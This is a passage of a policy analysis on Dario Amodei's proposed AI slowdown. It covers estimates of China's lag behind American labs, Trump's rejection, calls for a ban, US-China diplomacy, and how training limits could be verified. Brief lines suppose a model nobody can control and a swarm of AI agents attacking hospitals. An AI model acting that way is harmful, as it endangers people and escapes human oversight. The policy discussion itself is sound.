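The table's most doubtful assumption is that China would keep its speed if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories gain speed by following American ones. They distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.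 The earlier calculation from computing totals gave almost the same figures. Both estimates use rough inputs, so their agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

If following is worth about seven months, a slower leader also slows the follower. ChinaTalk distinguishes two cases:

- American laboratories go on building models but release them six months later. Chinese laboratories then lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap may stay the same or even grow. Anthropic's hold on general releases is a small example.
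- American laboratories accept limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

In the second case, losing half its computing power would set a laboratory back by less than one step in ability, because each step takes several times more computing power than the last. At the growth rates used earlier for the Chinese lag, halving American compute would set American laboratories back about three to six months. A lead of six or seven months would survive that, though perhaps barely, while a four-month lead might not.

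ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and may not need an agreement with China. That seems right for short waits and delayed releases, but it is less reassuring for a slowdown of a year or two. Chinese laboratories that caught up would probably slow down because they would have nobody to follow, but the United States would still have lost its lead. The curbs Amodei wants could allow more time for a slowdown, but in the earlier calculation, cutting off all smuggled and rented chips added only about three months, roughly the length of one wait.

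### Would any rule let China catch up?

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported that he called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had himself told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

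A single wait of 60 to 90 days would not lose the lead, even if the whole wait came off it. Trump's argument is stronger against the power to extend the wait, since an agency could use up several months of the lead through extensions without deciding to give it up. Congress could guard against that by requiring the agency to publish its estimate of the lead, however rough, with each extension. Amodei can also reply that Trump's own administration allows case-by-case sales of H200 chips, which would shorten the lead without making any model safer.

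Terry (2026), in the conservative *National Review* article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trump could still veto a bill.

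### Why not a ban?

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, thinks slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote on the evening Amodei's second essay appeared. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes it can be safe. He promises to stop if he no longer believes it can be safe. A ban in America alone would eventually erase any American lead. Supporters of a ban can answer, as Tegmark does, that a machine nobody can control gives no advantage to the country that builds it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a year or two would be enough to learn how to control such systems. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain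 why he thinks they can be built safely, or how he would notice if they couldn't.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every country joined. If he would not, China is not what stops him from supporting a ban, and he would have to defend his position using only arguments about AI's benefits and safety.

### Can Washington contain China and cooperate with it?

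Chinese commentators rejected the combination of a slowdown and an American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen that lead. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. Some American critics agree. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

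Containment and agreement can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties in the 1970s and 1980s while Washington and its allies kept advanced technology from Moscow. But those governments had roughly equal nuclear forces, and each could accept a limit without admitting defeat. Amodei is asking China to accept limits while it is behind, and to stay behind. He also opposes loosening export controls, the concession Beijing would probably want most.

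China could still have its own reasons to agree. A Chinese laboratory could lose control of a model too, and an accident at an American one could harm China. Both are stronger reasons for narrow agreements about accidents than for a shared limit on progress.

### The US-China dialogue

So far the two governments have reached only a narrow agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

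An incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese hospitals, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel does not limit anyone's training. In a footnote to his November review of his three steps, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. As of early December, the dialogue was not known to have produced any agreement to slow AI development.

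### Could each side check the other?

A cap on the largest training runs would be the easiest training limit to verify. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a run on 100,000 of them needs about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would need only about 3 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory, so inspectors could easily miss them.

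Even at a large site, power use does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers. Inspectors would need the operator's records or a monitoring feature inside the chips. The tracking Congress is considering would show where a chip is, but not how it is being used. China would also have to trust American hardware or let foreigners examine its own chips.

The 60- to 90-day wait would be even harder to check. A laboratory would break it by letting a new model write code for the next one, and from outside that looks like any other programming. Because safety research would probably stay exempt, as it is at Anthropic, an inspector would have to read the work and judge its purpose. That is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification. A joint slowdown would need evaluators whom Beijing trusts inside Anthropic and evaluators whom Washington trusts inside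 DeepSeek. Mowshowitz writes that even the American laboratories that volunteered have not given their evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. They would be far more reluctant to admit anyone acceptable to Beijing.

A longer American lead would make imperfect checks easier for Washington to accept. If China broke an agreement and inspectors took three months to notice, while American laboratories stood still, a four-month lead would shrink to one month, but a 12-month lead would shrink only to nine. Beijing would have no such margin, because an American breach would leave it even further behind. China would therefore need stricter verification than the United States before it could safely sign, and the wider the lead Anthropic seeks, the stricter that verification would have to be.
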